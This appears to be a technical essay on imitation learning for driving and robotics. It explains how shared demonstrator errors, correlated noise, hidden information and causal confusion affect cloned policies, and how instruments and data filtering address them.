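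Real drivers' errors are correlated across conditions. When two drivers make the same pass, chosen at random from the example, the second has a 2.3 per cent chance of erring if nothing else is known. If the first driver is known to have erred, that chance rises to 12 per cent, because the junction is then much more likely to be an empty four-way stop. The correlation between their errors is 0.1, even if the drivers never influence each other.

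Statisticians convert such a correlation $r$ among $n$ voters into an effective sample size, the number of independent voters whose vote share would fluctuate as much:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

A thousand drivers with a correlation of 0.1 count as about 10 independent drivers, and so do a million, because the formula approaches $1/r$ as $n$ grows.

The effective sample size is easy to misread. Eleven truly independent drivers who each erred in 2.3 per cent of passes would produce a wrong majority less than once in ten million passes. In the example, a majority of the thousand drivers is wrong once in 200, because all the wrong majorities fall at one junction type. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on combining unreliable problem-solvers, gives the limit that matters here:

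$$\lim_{n\to\infty}P(\text{majority wrong})=P\left(p(S)<\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here $S$ stands for the circumstances all voters share, and $p(S)$ is the chance that one voter is right in them. The limit is the fraction of situations in which most people err, which in the example is the 0.5 per cent in the last row of the table. If the shared circumstances make people less reliable but most are still right, the correct answer still wins, although it takes more voters.

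Recent tests on language models show that pooling can leave shared errors in place. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that a panel of four models agreed unanimously on a wrong answer to six of 198 hard science questions. It traces the four cases it considers genuine to a convention or rule of thumb that the models shared, similar to the rolling stop among drivers.

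### Chess models that beat their teachers

Voting also explains how a policy can outperform everyone it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to predict the next move in human chess games from an online database of about a billion games. They capped player ratings in the training data at 1000, 1300 or 1500, and gave each network only the moves and result of each game. To rate the networks on the same scale, they had each one play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths.

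At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. The third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues also prove that if all demonstrators contribute equally in every situation, a policy sampled at a temperature of 1 cannot beat the best demonstrator, because its expected score is the average of theirs.

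Most of the gain came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the weakest-trained network's estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. Zhang and colleagues argue that weak players choose reasonable moves until they blunder at a critical moment, and that different players blunder differently, so the best move collects the most votes. They suggest that the 1500 network failed because its teachers' choices were less varied. Variety in common positions did fall as the rating cap rose, but three networks are too few to establish the cause.

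The experiment does not show how the networks played in positions where most 1000-rated players make the same mistake. A rating summarises whole games, just as the fleet average summarises all junctions, so the networks could have made a few shared blunders more consistently than the players they were trained on and still gained 500 points.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separated the two kinds of error in a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places and simulated experts who each knew only some of them. In one experiment, each expert had 20 per cent of the facts right and made up the rest independently. A language model trained on the writings of 100 such experts answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer, and close to 20 per cent when it sampled. The most likely answer was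 usually correct, even though four in five statements in the training data were false, because the false statements disagreed with one another.

Abreu and colleagues note that the vote no longer helps when non-experts share a misconception. A model can still learn the right answer if the people who know it contribute more of the data on that subject. The model became almost perfectly accurate when trained on enough simulated experts who wrote mostly about what they knew, even though each knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts.

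Ordinary driving does not meet that condition. A careful driver passes through no more empty four-way stops than a careless one, so careful drivers' examples get no extra weight there. A company can give them extra weight by selecting clips. In the example, full stops would become the most likely action once each counted for more than 2.3 rolling stops.

Independent errors can also do lasting damage when one error spoils everything after it. Sriraman and colleagues trained small language models to add 31 numbers step by step, copying a teacher that had a 20 per cent chance of erring at each written symbol and wrote random symbols after its first error. The models trained by behavioral cloning learned nothing from more than a million demonstrations. Such a teacher has about a one in 1,000 chance of writing even 31 symbols without an error, so almost every demonstration ended in random symbols.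 Scattered errors are far less harmful on the road, because drivers usually recover from a late brake within seconds.

### Experiments with wrong labels

Image classification offers the most controlled evidence, because researchers can choose how many labels to corrupt and know exactly which ones are wrong. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled images of handwritten digits for each correctly labelled one. Their network still classified more than 90 per cent of clean test images correctly, although only about 11 in every 101 training labels were right. The random labels were spread across all the digits, so their effects roughly cancelled. Noisier data required more correctly labelled examples. Reaching 90 per cent accuracy took about 2,000 of them with ten random labels per correctly labelled example, and about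 10,000 with 50.

With 20 noisy labels for each clean one, they then gradually concentrated the errors on particular digits until the most common wrong label was as frequent as the right one. Accuracy stayed close to the level for random noise through most of that range and fell only near the end, as the right label stopped being the most common. The experiment shows the same threshold as the junction example. Structured errors do little harm below it, which explains why developers can overlook them for a long time.

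Newer experiments suggest that random errors do almost no harm when the dataset is large enough. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) added one random wrong label for every correct one to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and accuracy fell from 95.3 to 85.4 per cent. But on the full ImageNet collection of 1.28 million images, a network trained with as many random labels as correct ones did no worse than one trained on clean labels, although it also received more training. Each training example shifts the network's weights, and the shifts from random errors largely average out, whereas those from consistent errors would add up.

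Even an error rate well below half can reduce a model's accuracy considerably if the errors have a pattern. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) cites experiments in which 20 per cent of labels were wrong in a way that depended on the class, and test accuracy dropped by up to about 20 per cent. The error rate in some classes could have been much higher than the overall 20 per cent.

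In all these experiments the chance of a wrong label depended at most on the class, whereas a driver's error depends on the scene. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, came closer to scene-dependent error. They blurred, darkened or otherwise degraded images and had a group of classifiers label the results. A dog in a low-contrast image, for instance, loses detail in its fur and snout and looks like a black cat, so the classifiers make the same error for the same reason. Operators who scrape the gripper on a shelf corner that their camera shows poorly share an error in a similar way. Two popular methods for training on noisy labels, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, failed on some of these datasets in ways they did not when the classifiers, rather than the images, were degraded to produce comparable error rates. Good results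 on random label noise are therefore weak evidence that a method will handle scene-dependent errors such as rolling stops.

Whether an error survives also depends on how well the learner can predict it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a study of strong models trained on weaker models' labels, compared random mistakes with mistakes that the strong model could easily reproduce from its own inputs, and found that the structure of the mistakes mattered greatly, as well as their number. A car's outward-facing cameras can record the empty cross street that prompts a rolling stop but not the child in the back seat who distracts a driver, so the rolling stop is easier to predict.

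### Common and incorrect, rare and correct

Mobileye uses this arithmetic to argue against end-to-end driving systems, in which a single network turns camera video into driving. In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a presentation to investors, chief executive Shashua and chief technology officer Shalev-Shwartz object that the training objective favours "common & incorrect" over "rare & correct" behaviour. Their examples are rolling stops, rude drivers who cut into a queue, and reckless drivers.

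The rolling stop fits the argument well, but the other two examples fit only partly. Reckless drivers are a minority under most conditions, so a policy that takes the most likely action would leave out their behaviour, and one that samples would reproduce it only as often as it occurs. Cutting in would become the policy's normal behaviour only where most drivers do it, perhaps at one notorious motorway exit. The objection therefore holds only for errors that are common in the specific condition where they occur.

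Mobileye has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The presentation compares Mobileye's approach with those of Tesla and Waymo and recommends Mobileye's, which combines separate systems and includes explicit safety formulas that Mobileye says distinguish correct behaviour from incorrect. The mathematics is still valid, but it applies to pure imitation, and leading developers no longer rely on that alone. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz themselves observe that developers of language models use rewards to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Developers of driving systems can use rewards in the same way.

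Companies can also change the data. In *Autonomous decisions*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024) acknowledge that Tesla had to remove rolling stops from its training data. They argue that this only moves hand-written code, and its bugs, from the car into data preparation, where engineers have fewer established ways to find bugs. Their warning about effort and reliability is fair, but they concede that a company can correct a shared error once it knows about it.

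The amount of correction needed depends on how the policy chooses its actions. If a team discarded 90 per cent of the rolling stops in the example, 7 would remain for every 30 full stops. A policy that takes the most likely action would then stop every time, while one that samples its actions would still roll in 19 per cent of passes.

### Rare conditions

So far the example has assumed ample data for every condition. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), which Mobileye published in May of that year, analyses what happens when a condition is very rare. It studies a small artificial network that receives one common kind of input 90 per cent of the time. This input has two equally correct answers, much as a driver may pass an obstacle on either side, and the training label is one of them chosen at random. Each rare input has one correct answer.

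Training adjusts the network a little after each example. Over $T$ examples, an input with probability $p$ appears about $pT$ times, and each appearance pushes the relevant weight in the same direction. The common input pushes that weight too, in random directions, because its labels keep changing even after the network has learned the right probabilities. Random pushes partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of $T$. In a problem with $d$ dimensions, just a fraction of each push falls on the weight in question, and the ratio of signal to noise is roughly

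$$\frac{pT}{\sqrt{T/d}}=p\sqrt{Td}.$$

The network learns the rare input reliably once this ratio reaches about 1, which takes on the order of $1/(d\,p^{2})$ examples. An input that is ten times rarer therefore needs a hundred times as much data. The earlier guarantee for behavioral cloning implies only ten times as much, because it describes the best-fitting policy and does not account for the difficulty of finding it by small steps.

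With $d=1{,}000$ and constants ignored, the empty four-way stop at $p=0.005$ would need only 40 examples to meet this threshold, so noise from other scenes hardly interferes with a policy learning to roll through it. A situation that occurs once in a million passes would need a billion examples, about 1,000 of them showing that situation. The total data needed depends on how many such situations there are. In the analysis, halving the remaining error takes 16 times as much data when rare inputs thin out fairly quickly, and about 1,000 times as much when they thin out slowly.

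When a situation is rare, the policy may have too little data to learn how people behave in it, whether they handle it correctly in an unusual way or share a bad habit. The policy will probably do whatever it does in similar situations instead.

The analysis is weaker as a forecast for real cars. Its network has one hidden layer, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua only conjecture that deeper networks would fare worse. They also allow the correct answer for each rare input to be arbitrary, so nothing learned from other inputs helps. A driving network can apply what it learned from braking for common obstacles to a rare scene such as a flooded junction. Developers can also collect rare scenes deliberately, which raises $p$. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua accept that end-to-end learning can still work, and they close by directing readers to Mobileye's own solution.

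### How an error spreads to similar conditions

When a network reuses what it has learned, it can carry an error to places where people did not make it. A network converts each scene into an internal list of numbers rather than storing a separate rule for each junction, and scenes with similar numbers lead to similar actions. Chess networks depend on this because most positions after about the fifteenth move are unique and do not appear in the training data. Zhang and colleagues found that their networks placed games with similar prospects close together internally, and they credit this with extending the players' skill to new positions, but the same mechanism could also spread the players' errors.

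Suppose that the policy's data include a second kind of stop, where only the side road has a sign and cross traffic does not slow down. When the crossing looks empty, 70 per cent of drivers roll through the four-way stop, but only 10 per cent roll through the side-road stop, because a car could appear at speed. The two look much alike on approach. If the network has not yet learned to tell them apart, it assigns both the same probability of rolling:

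$$P(\text{roll})=0.7w+0.1(1-w)$$

Here $w$ is the share of four-way stops among these passes. Once $w$ exceeds two-thirds, the probability of rolling through is above one half, and a policy that takes the most likely action rolls through both kinds of stop. It does this at the side-road stop even though nine in ten drivers behaved correctly there. The error is also more dangerous there than at a four-way stop, because the cross traffic has no reason to slow down.

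The same formula can also predict a good outcome. If side-road stops make up more than a third of the passes, the policy stops at both places, and the good habit from one suppresses the bad habit from the other. More examples of the side-road stop would help in either case, if the cameras can see what distinguishes it, because they would train the network to treat the two places separately.

Networks can also combine things they learned separately. Abreu and colleagues asked a model questions that required two facts, each known to a different simulated expert, so no single expert could have answered them. The model got 34 per cent right, against 20 per cent for a simple guessing strategy, and over 60 per cent when it could write out the intermediate step. A driving policy might similarly combine a habit of rolling through empty junctions with competent driving in fog. It might then roll through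 a foggy junction that only looks empty, even if every driver in the pool had stopped at foggy junctions. Counting errors separately for each condition would not predict this error, because the recordings from foggy junctions would contain none.

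## Handling noise that persists over time and information the policy lacks

Even in a condition with ample data, behavioral cloning can learn a rule that no demonstrator followed. This can happen when noise lasts for several steps, as with a gust of wind or a sticky brake, or when the demonstrator had information that the policy lacks. In both cases the demonstrators may have acted well. Researchers have found remedies for both problems, but these don't correct a habit that demonstrators share, such as the rolling stop, so a team needs to know which problem it has.

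### How a gust becomes a habit

Imagine a car on a straight road in a crosswind. Let $s_t$ be its distance from the centre of the lane at step $t$, and $a_t$ its sideways movement during that step:

$$s_{t+1}=s_t+a_t,\qquad a_t=-0.5\,s_t+u_t$$

The driver intends to correct half the distance at every step. The wind adds $u_t$ to this correction, and the car's computer records the sum as the driver's action. Each gust lasts two steps and blows at half strength in the second, so $u_t=e_t+0.5\,e_{t-1}$. The gusts $e_t$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1.

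A gust from the right pushes the car left of centre. One step later, the gust is still blowing at half strength, so the car returns more slowly than the driver intended. The recordings therefore contain many cases where a car left of centre moves only slightly to the right. The cameras do not record the wind, so the policy learns the weak correction as if the driver had intended it.

An ordinary regression of action on position shows how large the mistake is. Its slope is the covariance of the two (a measure of how far they vary together) divided by the variance of the position:

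$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s_t,a_t)}{\mathrm{Var}(s_t)}=-0.5+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s_t,u_t)}{\mathrm{Var}(s_t)}=-0.5+\frac{0.5}{2.33}\approx-0.29$$

The covariance of 0.5 comes from $e_{t-1}$, the only gust that affects both the current position and the current wind. Substituting the driver's rule into the first equation gives $s_{t+1}=0.5\,s_t+u_t$. The long-run variance $V$ then satisfies $V=0.25V+1.75$, so $V$ is 2.33.

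Even with unlimited recordings, the learned policy thus corrects 29 per cent of the distance at each step instead of 50. If the car starts a metre off centre in still air, it is still 19 centimetres off after five steps under the learned policy, compared with 3 under the driver's rule. In the original wind, the car's typical distance from the centre is about 31 per cent greater under the policy than under the driver's rule.

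### Using an earlier position as an instrument

Economists have used instruments to deal with hidden influences of this kind since the 1920s. An instrument is a variable that helps predict the input, is unrelated to the hidden noise, and affects the output only through the input.

The car's previous position, $s_{t-1}$, meets all three requirements. It helps to predict the current position. The wind at step $t$ consists of $e_t$ and $e_{t-1}$, and both gusts began too late to affect $s_{t-1}$. The driver also responds only to where the car is now. Replacing one $s_t$ with $s_{t-1}$ in each part of the regression formula gives

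$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s_{t-1},a_t)}{\mathrm{Cov}(s_{t-1},s_t)}=\frac{-0.833}{1.667}=-0.5,$$

which is the driver's actual rule.

If a group of cars are all one metre to the left at step $t-1$, they are on average 0.71 metres to the left one step later, and they then move on average 0.36 metres to the right. The two gusts that disturb this movement are equally likely to blow left or right, so their effects average out across the group. Dividing 0.36 by 0.71 gives the correction of one half.

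### DoubIL and ResiduIL

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, extended this idea to neural network policies. They assume that the noise is added to the intended action and averages zero, that each disturbance affects two consecutive actions, and that the expert always intends the same action in the same state. For their performance guarantee, they also assume that the same kind of noise will affect the policy when it is deployed. Their main example is wind acting on a quadcopter. Another is shared control, in which an assistance system alters the user's intended action. A fleet could have this problem if a lane-keeping assistant adjusted the steering while the car was recording.

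Their first algorithm, DoubIL, applies imitation learning twice. It starts with an ordinary cloned policy, which is still biased. A simulator uses this policy to produce several possible next states for each recorded state. DoubIL then trains a second policy so that its average action over the simulated states matches the action the expert took next. The noise in the simulated states is freshly drawn, so it is independent of the noise in the recorded action. The averaging is essential. In the crosswind example, an ordinary regression of the recorded actions on single simulated positions would give a correction of only about 0.26, because the fresh noise adds error to the input.

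ResiduIL needs no simulator. It sets two networks against each other:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{f}\;\mathbb{E}\left[2\,(a_t-\pi(s_t))\,f(s_{t-1})-f(s_{t-1})^2\right]$$

The network $f$ learns to predict the policy's error, $a_t-\pi(s_t)$, from the previous state, and the policy $\pi$ is adjusted until $f$ cannot do so. In the example, a policy with a correction of 0.29 makes errors that average −0.15 times the previous position, so the previous position helps $f$ predict them. At a correction of 0.5, the only remaining error comes from the wind, which the previous position does not predict.

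Swamy and colleagues tested both algorithms in simulation. They trained experts by reinforcement learning and added noise to each action, consisting of a new random draw plus the draw from the previous step. The standard deviation was 0.5 for a simplified lunar lander, 2 for a four-legged "ant" and 3 for a running "half cheetah". On the lander, both algorithms matched the expert's intended actions more closely than behavioral cloning, especially when there were few demonstrations. On the other two tasks, they clearly outperformed cloning and, with enough data, came close to the expert. The researchers built the noise to fit their assumptions, so the experiments show that the algorithms work when those assumptions hold, but not how often the noise in human driving has this form.

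The guarantee also depends on how strong the instrument is:

$$J(\pi_{\text{demo}})-J(\hat\pi)\le c\,\kappa\,\epsilon\,H^2$$

As before, $J$ is expected performance and $H$ is the number of steps. The term $\epsilon$ is the part of the policy's error that is still predictable from the previous state, and $c$ describes the shape of the noise. The factor $\kappa$ is 1 for a perfect instrument and grows as the earlier state becomes less informative about the current one.

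### Noise that lasts longer

If a gust blows for a third step, again at half strength, it affects $s_{t-1}$ before it disturbs $a_t$. The previous position is then no longer a valid instrument, so the calculation must go back one step further.

| Duration of each gust | Ordinary regression | Instrument $s_{t-1}$ | Instrument $s_{t-2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Three steps | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

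Taking the instrument from further back is safer but requires more data. With two-step gusts, the correlation between the instrument and the current position is 0.71 one step back, and it halves with every further step. Each halving roughly quadruples the number of recordings needed for the same precision.

Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, found the same weakness in practice. Both DoubIL and ResiduIL performed markedly worse when each disturbance affected three actions instead of two. The paper proposes a test for choosing the instrument. For each candidate earlier state, the test finds a rule whose errors average zero given that state, then checks whether the errors are fully independent of it. With enough recordings, the test identified the right state in more than 80 per cent of cases under every noise distribution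 tested, and in about 90 per cent on the half cheetah and the ant.

Zeng and colleagues prove that the test cannot work in every system. If all relationships are linear and all noise follows a bell curve, an invalid instrument passes as easily as a valid one, because uncorrelated quantities in such systems are also independent. The crosswind example is linear, so with bell-curve gusts the test would accept $s_{t-1}$ for three-step noise and return a correction of 0.31. Zeng and colleagues also used bell-curve noise by default, but their simulators are nonlinear.

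An engineer may instead have to estimate from experience how long the noise lasts. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, tested estimates that were too low. Their algorithm, DML-IL, uses the whole history up to $k$ steps ago as its instrument, where $k$ is the estimated duration. They trained it on 40 recordings of 500 steps each, with noise that lasted ten steps, and scored the policies on a scale from 0 for random behaviour to 1 for an undisturbed expert. On the half cheetah task, the policy scored 0.72 with the correct $k$ of 10 and 0.69 with $k=6$, but 0.35 with $k=5$ and 0.09 with $k=1$. In a simulated ticket-pricing task the decline was steadier, from 0.62 at $k=10$ to 0.32 at $k=5$ and 0.07 at $k=1$. Overestimating the duration keeps the instrument valid but weakens it. Shao and colleagues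 acknowledge that an engineer generally cannot confirm the true duration from the data.

### Why a shared error remains

All of these methods depend on the noise fading over time. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains that noise correlated across all time steps is indistinguishable from what the expert intended.

For example, if a crosswind $u$ stays constant throughout a drive, the car settles at a distance of $2u$ from the centre, where the driver's correction balances the wind and the recorded movement is zero. On another day, with a different wind, the car settles at a different distance and the movement is again zero. The pooled recordings therefore show cars at many distances from the centre, none of them moving back towards it. Ordinary regression gives a correction of zero, and so does using any earlier position as an instrument.

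A systematic local error is even harder to remove, because it really is part of what people intend to do. Suppose that drivers would follow a good policy $\pi^*$ except for a habit $b$ that depends on the situation:

$$a_t=\left[\pi^*(s_t)+b(s_t)\right]+u_t$$

An instrument separates the bracket from $u_t$, but nothing in the recordings separates the two terms inside the bracket. Shao and colleagues' assumptions reflect this by counting any nonzero average of the noise as part of the expert's policy. At the empty four-way stop, the method might remove the effect of a sticky brake from the speeds at which people cross the line, but it would then copy the rolling stop more accurately.

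### What the driver knew and the policy cannot observe

When the policy lacks information that the driver had, by contrast, the driver was right to act on the unrecorded influence. Suppose that drivers approaching a green light hear a siren in 2 per cent of passes and stop. If the car has no microphone, its sensor recordings of these approaches look like all the others. A policy that takes the most likely action therefore never stops, while one that samples its actions stops in 2 per cent of passes, whether or not there is a siren.

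Better imitation cannot solve this, because a car that cannot hear may need to do something that no driver demonstrated. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a maze of 13 by 13 cells. The demonstrator always knew where the goal was and went straight to it. The learner could see only nearby cells, so it needed to search, but it had no examples of searching, and the cloned policy performed poorly. When both had the same view, whether full or restricted, cloning quickly learned the best policy.

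Their main benchmark applies the idea to real traffic, using nine-second scenes of human driving recorded by Waymo, 152,808 for training and 44,097 for testing. They limited what the simulated car could perceive. In some versions it saw only within a radius of 4 or 6 metres, or within a 120-degree cone reaching 4 metres. In others, they blurred its own position by about 3 metres or hid each surrounding vehicle 70 per cent of the time. They compared cloning alone with cloning plus a small reinforcement-learning penalty for collisions and leaving the road.

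| View | Collision, cloning alone | Collision, with penalty | Left the road, cloning alone | Left the road, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 22.2% | 21.2% | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| Circle, 6 m | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Circle, 4 m | 24.3% | 24.3% | 7.2% | 4.3% |
| Cone, 4 m | 25.2% | 24.7% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

The percentages are shares of test scenes. Grislain and colleagues conclude that missing information makes cloned policies unsafe and that the penalty helps, but the second conclusion is better supported. The penalty reduced departures from the road in every version, and the researchers report that the penalised car braked hard when something entered its small field of view, which human drivers with a wider view did not need to do. But limiting the car's view to 4 metres raised the cloned policy's collision rate by only two or three percentage points, so most of its collisions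 probably had other causes. The penalty also helped with a full view. Grislain and colleagues note that even a full view lacks things people perceive, such as traffic sounds, but the penalty may help any imperfect policy.

*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) changed the demonstrator instead of the learner. In the driving simulator CARLA, researchers commonly record a program that knows the exact position and speed of every road user, then train a policy to copy it from camera and laser data. *LEAD* restricted the program to what the policy could perceive. The program no longer reacted to pedestrians or traffic lights outside the camera's view. It also drove more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and left more room for oncoming cars when turning across traffic.

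They then trained the same network on the same amount of data from each version of the program. CARLA's driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that falls with every infraction. On 36 routes of about two kilometres, the policy's score rose from 22.5 to 34.1. On 220 routes of about 150 metres, it rose only from 83.6 to 84.9, perhaps because mistakes have less time to accumulate on a short route. The two versions of the program drove about equally well, both scoring 73 on the long routes, so the policy's gain came from demonstrations that were easier to copy.

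A policy may also lack information about where the driver is heading. The program had the full route, but the policy received one target point at a time and tended to steer straight at it, even through traffic. After a change to the network, Nguyen and colleagues gave the policy the previous, current and next points. The score rose from 87.3 to 89.3 on the short routes and from 40.7 to 42.1 on the long routes, though the gain on the long routes was within the variation between runs.

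*LEAD* is stronger evidence than *IGDrivSim* that a mismatch between the demonstrator's information and the policy's does harm, because its main comparison changed only the demonstrations. But its demonstrator was a program that engineers could edit, and Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the approach works with human demonstrations. A car company cannot keep its customers from using information the policy lacks, such as the sound of a siren. A robot laboratory can have its operators work from the robot's own camera images, but this may create new shared errors wherever the camera shows the scene poorly.

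### Observations that mislead

Adding more sensors or a longer memory can also make a policy worse, because the policy may rely on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action without causing it, an error called causal confusion. In the standard example, a policy learns to brake when the dashboard brake light is on. Bansal and colleagues' car made the same error when it learned to stop in response to its own slowing instead of the sign.

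In 2019, Codevilla, Santana and colleagues described a failure they named the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. A car waiting at a red light is stationary for many recorded instants and starts moving in only a few, so the policy learned that a stationary car stays stationary. In their simulator, the share of test drives that failed because the car would not move grew with the amount of training data. In most settings their policy did best with 10 hours of demonstrations, not 50 or 100. Training the network to also estimate the car's speed from the image made it rely less on the speedometer, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

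Codevilla and colleagues blamed the decline on data that grew faster in volume than in variety. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, show that this cannot be the whole explanation. They programmed simulated robot arms to move like human operators, smoothly and with each action depending on earlier ones. On one task, a policy trained on 50,000 demonstrations did slightly but measurably worse than one trained on 10,000 from the same source.

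Park and Levine also found that policies that chose a new action 50 times a second failed almost completely on two tasks, even with an unlimited supply of fresh demonstrations, while policies that committed to 25 actions at a time succeeded. One possible reason is compounding error, since choosing more often gives more chances to err. But they cite an experiment on human demonstrations in which a policy that chose at every step, using an older observation, did as well as one that committed to several actions. That result supports the other explanation they consider, that human actions depend on more than the current state.

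Many robot policies still use only the current observation. *BPP* (2026) reports that adding past observations often hurts performance, because policies infer the previous action from them and copy it. *BPP* instead gives the policy a few meaningful past frames.

In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) use a causal diagram to choose the policy's inputs. In one of their tasks, a simulated ant walks through a maze in an unrecorded wind. The expert can see which way the ant is facing, but the learner has only a compass that the wind disturbs. The compass reading correlates with the expert's turns during training, but when the wind changes, a policy that relies on it walks into walls. The diagram shows that the compass should be left out. Ordinary methods almost never reached the goal in these tasks, while the best methods with selected inputs achieved about 90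 per cent of the expert's success rate on average.

Selecting the right inputs was not enough by itself. Plain cloning with them reached 89 per cent of the expert's success rate in a medium-sized maze, 71 per cent in a large one and 31 per cent when a simulated humanoid had to walk much further. The methods that did better also let the policy practise. All of these methods need a correct diagram. Engineers can draw one for a compass and a few joint angles, but hardly for the pixels from eight cameras.

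### Telling the three cases apart

When recorded behaviour in some condition looks wrong, a team can find out whether fading noise, hidden information or a shared error is responsible. It should look for hidden information first, because this can make the car's earlier states invalid as instruments. For example, a driver who is late for work may hurry for the whole trip, which affects both the earlier states and the current action.

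At the imaginary four-way stop, 140 of 200 drivers roll through and 60 stop. Reviewers could watch the footage from the seconds after each stop to see whether the driver had noticed a cyclist before the cameras did. They could also show drivers only the camera images up to the decision and ask what they would do. If the 60 stopped because they saw people the cameras had missed, hidden information explains the difference between the two groups. If reviewers find no sign of this, the drivers simply differ in whether they stop.

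The team can then compare the cloned policy with one trained using an instrument. Swamy and colleagues prove that, with a valid instrument and enough data, the difference between the two policies' actions in a state equals the average noise in that state. In the crosswind example, the policies differ by 0.21 metres for every metre off centre. The team should repeat the comparison with older instruments. If the results keep changing, as they do with three-step gusts, where they go from 0.31 to 0.50, either the noise lasts longer than the team assumed or the older instruments are too weak to trust.

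| Check | Fading noise | Hidden information | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add what the driver could perceive | Behaviour still looks wrong | Behaviour makes sense | Behaviour still looks wrong |
| Compare cloning with valid instruments | Results differ | Unreliable until the information is added | Results agree |
| Compare the intended action with the written standard | Meets it | Meets it, given what the driver knew | Breaks it |

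Persistent noise can be mistaken for a shared error because cloning and the instrument-based estimate agree in both cases. Comparing data across cars and days helps distinguish them. A misaligned wheel affects one car on every road, and a steady wind affects every car on the road that day, while the rolling stop appears in different cars on different days, wherever a four-way stop is empty.

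## Filtering demonstrations by comparing them with one another

A company with millions of clips cannot have people check each one against a written standard, so it needs software for curation, which means choosing, weighting, correcting or discarding demonstrations before or during training. The cheapest software uses only the demonstrations, comparing them with one another and marking down any that are unusual, jerky or hard to predict.

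Suppose that 100 recorded passes through the empty four-way stop contain 70 rolls at 4 mph and 30 full stops. A simple consensus filter computes the average speed at the line, 2.8 mph, and discards the 20 passes furthest from it. Each roll is 1.2 mph from the average and each full stop is 2.8 mph from it, so all 20 discarded passes are full stops. Rolls now make up 70 of the remaining 80 passes, which raises the error share from 70 to 87.5 per cent. Running the filter again removes the last ten full stops.

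The same filter does well when fewer than half of the passes are wrong:

| Wrong passes out of 100 | Share wrong after discarding 20 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0% |
| 20 | 0% |
| 30 | 12.5% |
| 40 | 25% |
| 60 | 75% |
| 70 | 87.5% |

As with majority voting, the result depends on whether most people are right in that condition. Published filters are more elaborate, but most depend on something similar.

### Consistency and coverage

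In 2023, Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, gave this kind of curation a theoretical basis. They argued that good data keep a policy in situations that its demonstrators also met. In their theory, this depends on two properties. Action divergence is the gap between the policy's actions and the demonstrators' in the same state, and transition diversity is how much the outcome of the same action in the same state varies. To assess human recordings, they measured how long the demonstrations last, how consistently people act in similar states, and how wide a range of states they visit. For consistency, they group nearby states and calculate how much the actions vary within each group:

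$$\text{action variance}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(a_j-\bar a_{C(s_j)}\right)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded instants, $C(s_j)$ is the group of states close to $s_j$, and $\bar a_{C(s_j)}$ is the average action in that group. Coverage is measured by the average group's share of the data. A small share means that the demonstrations are widely spread.

Belkhale and colleagues consider wide coverage only a coarse sign of quality, because its effect depends on how much there is and where it comes from. They programmed a simulated robot arm to place a square nut on a peg, and raised transition diversity by randomly disturbing its movements while recording 50 demonstrations. A policy trained with very small disturbances succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts. Moderate disturbances raised this to 70 per cent, because they pushed the arm into new positions from which the program demonstrated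 how to recover. The largest disturbances spread the 50 demonstrations too thinly, and success fell to 30 per cent. When they instead added noise to the program's own actions, coverage widened but the demonstrations became less consistent, and small datasets produced much worse policies.

They then measured human demonstrations of the same task from Robomimic, a public dataset whose six operators fall into three skill groups.

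| Operators | Policy's success | Action variance | Average length in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 36% | 0.062 | 190 |
| Okay | 12% | 0.099 | 250 |
| Worse | 2% | 0.061 | 350 |

The worst operators were as consistent as the best. Belkhale and colleagues noticed that the worst ones often grasped parts of the nut other than its handle, and suspect that a measure taken one step at a time misses such differences.

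At the four-way stop, the wrong change would improve the consistency measure. The consensus filter lowers the variance of speeds at the line from 3.36 to 1.75, and the variance would be zero if every driver rolled through at 4 mph.

### Ranking by smooth motion

Novice operators wobble, overshoot and correct themselves, which suggests ranking demonstrations by how smoothly the robot moves. Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, split the path of the robot's hand into slow and fast oscillations with a Fourier transform and add up their power:

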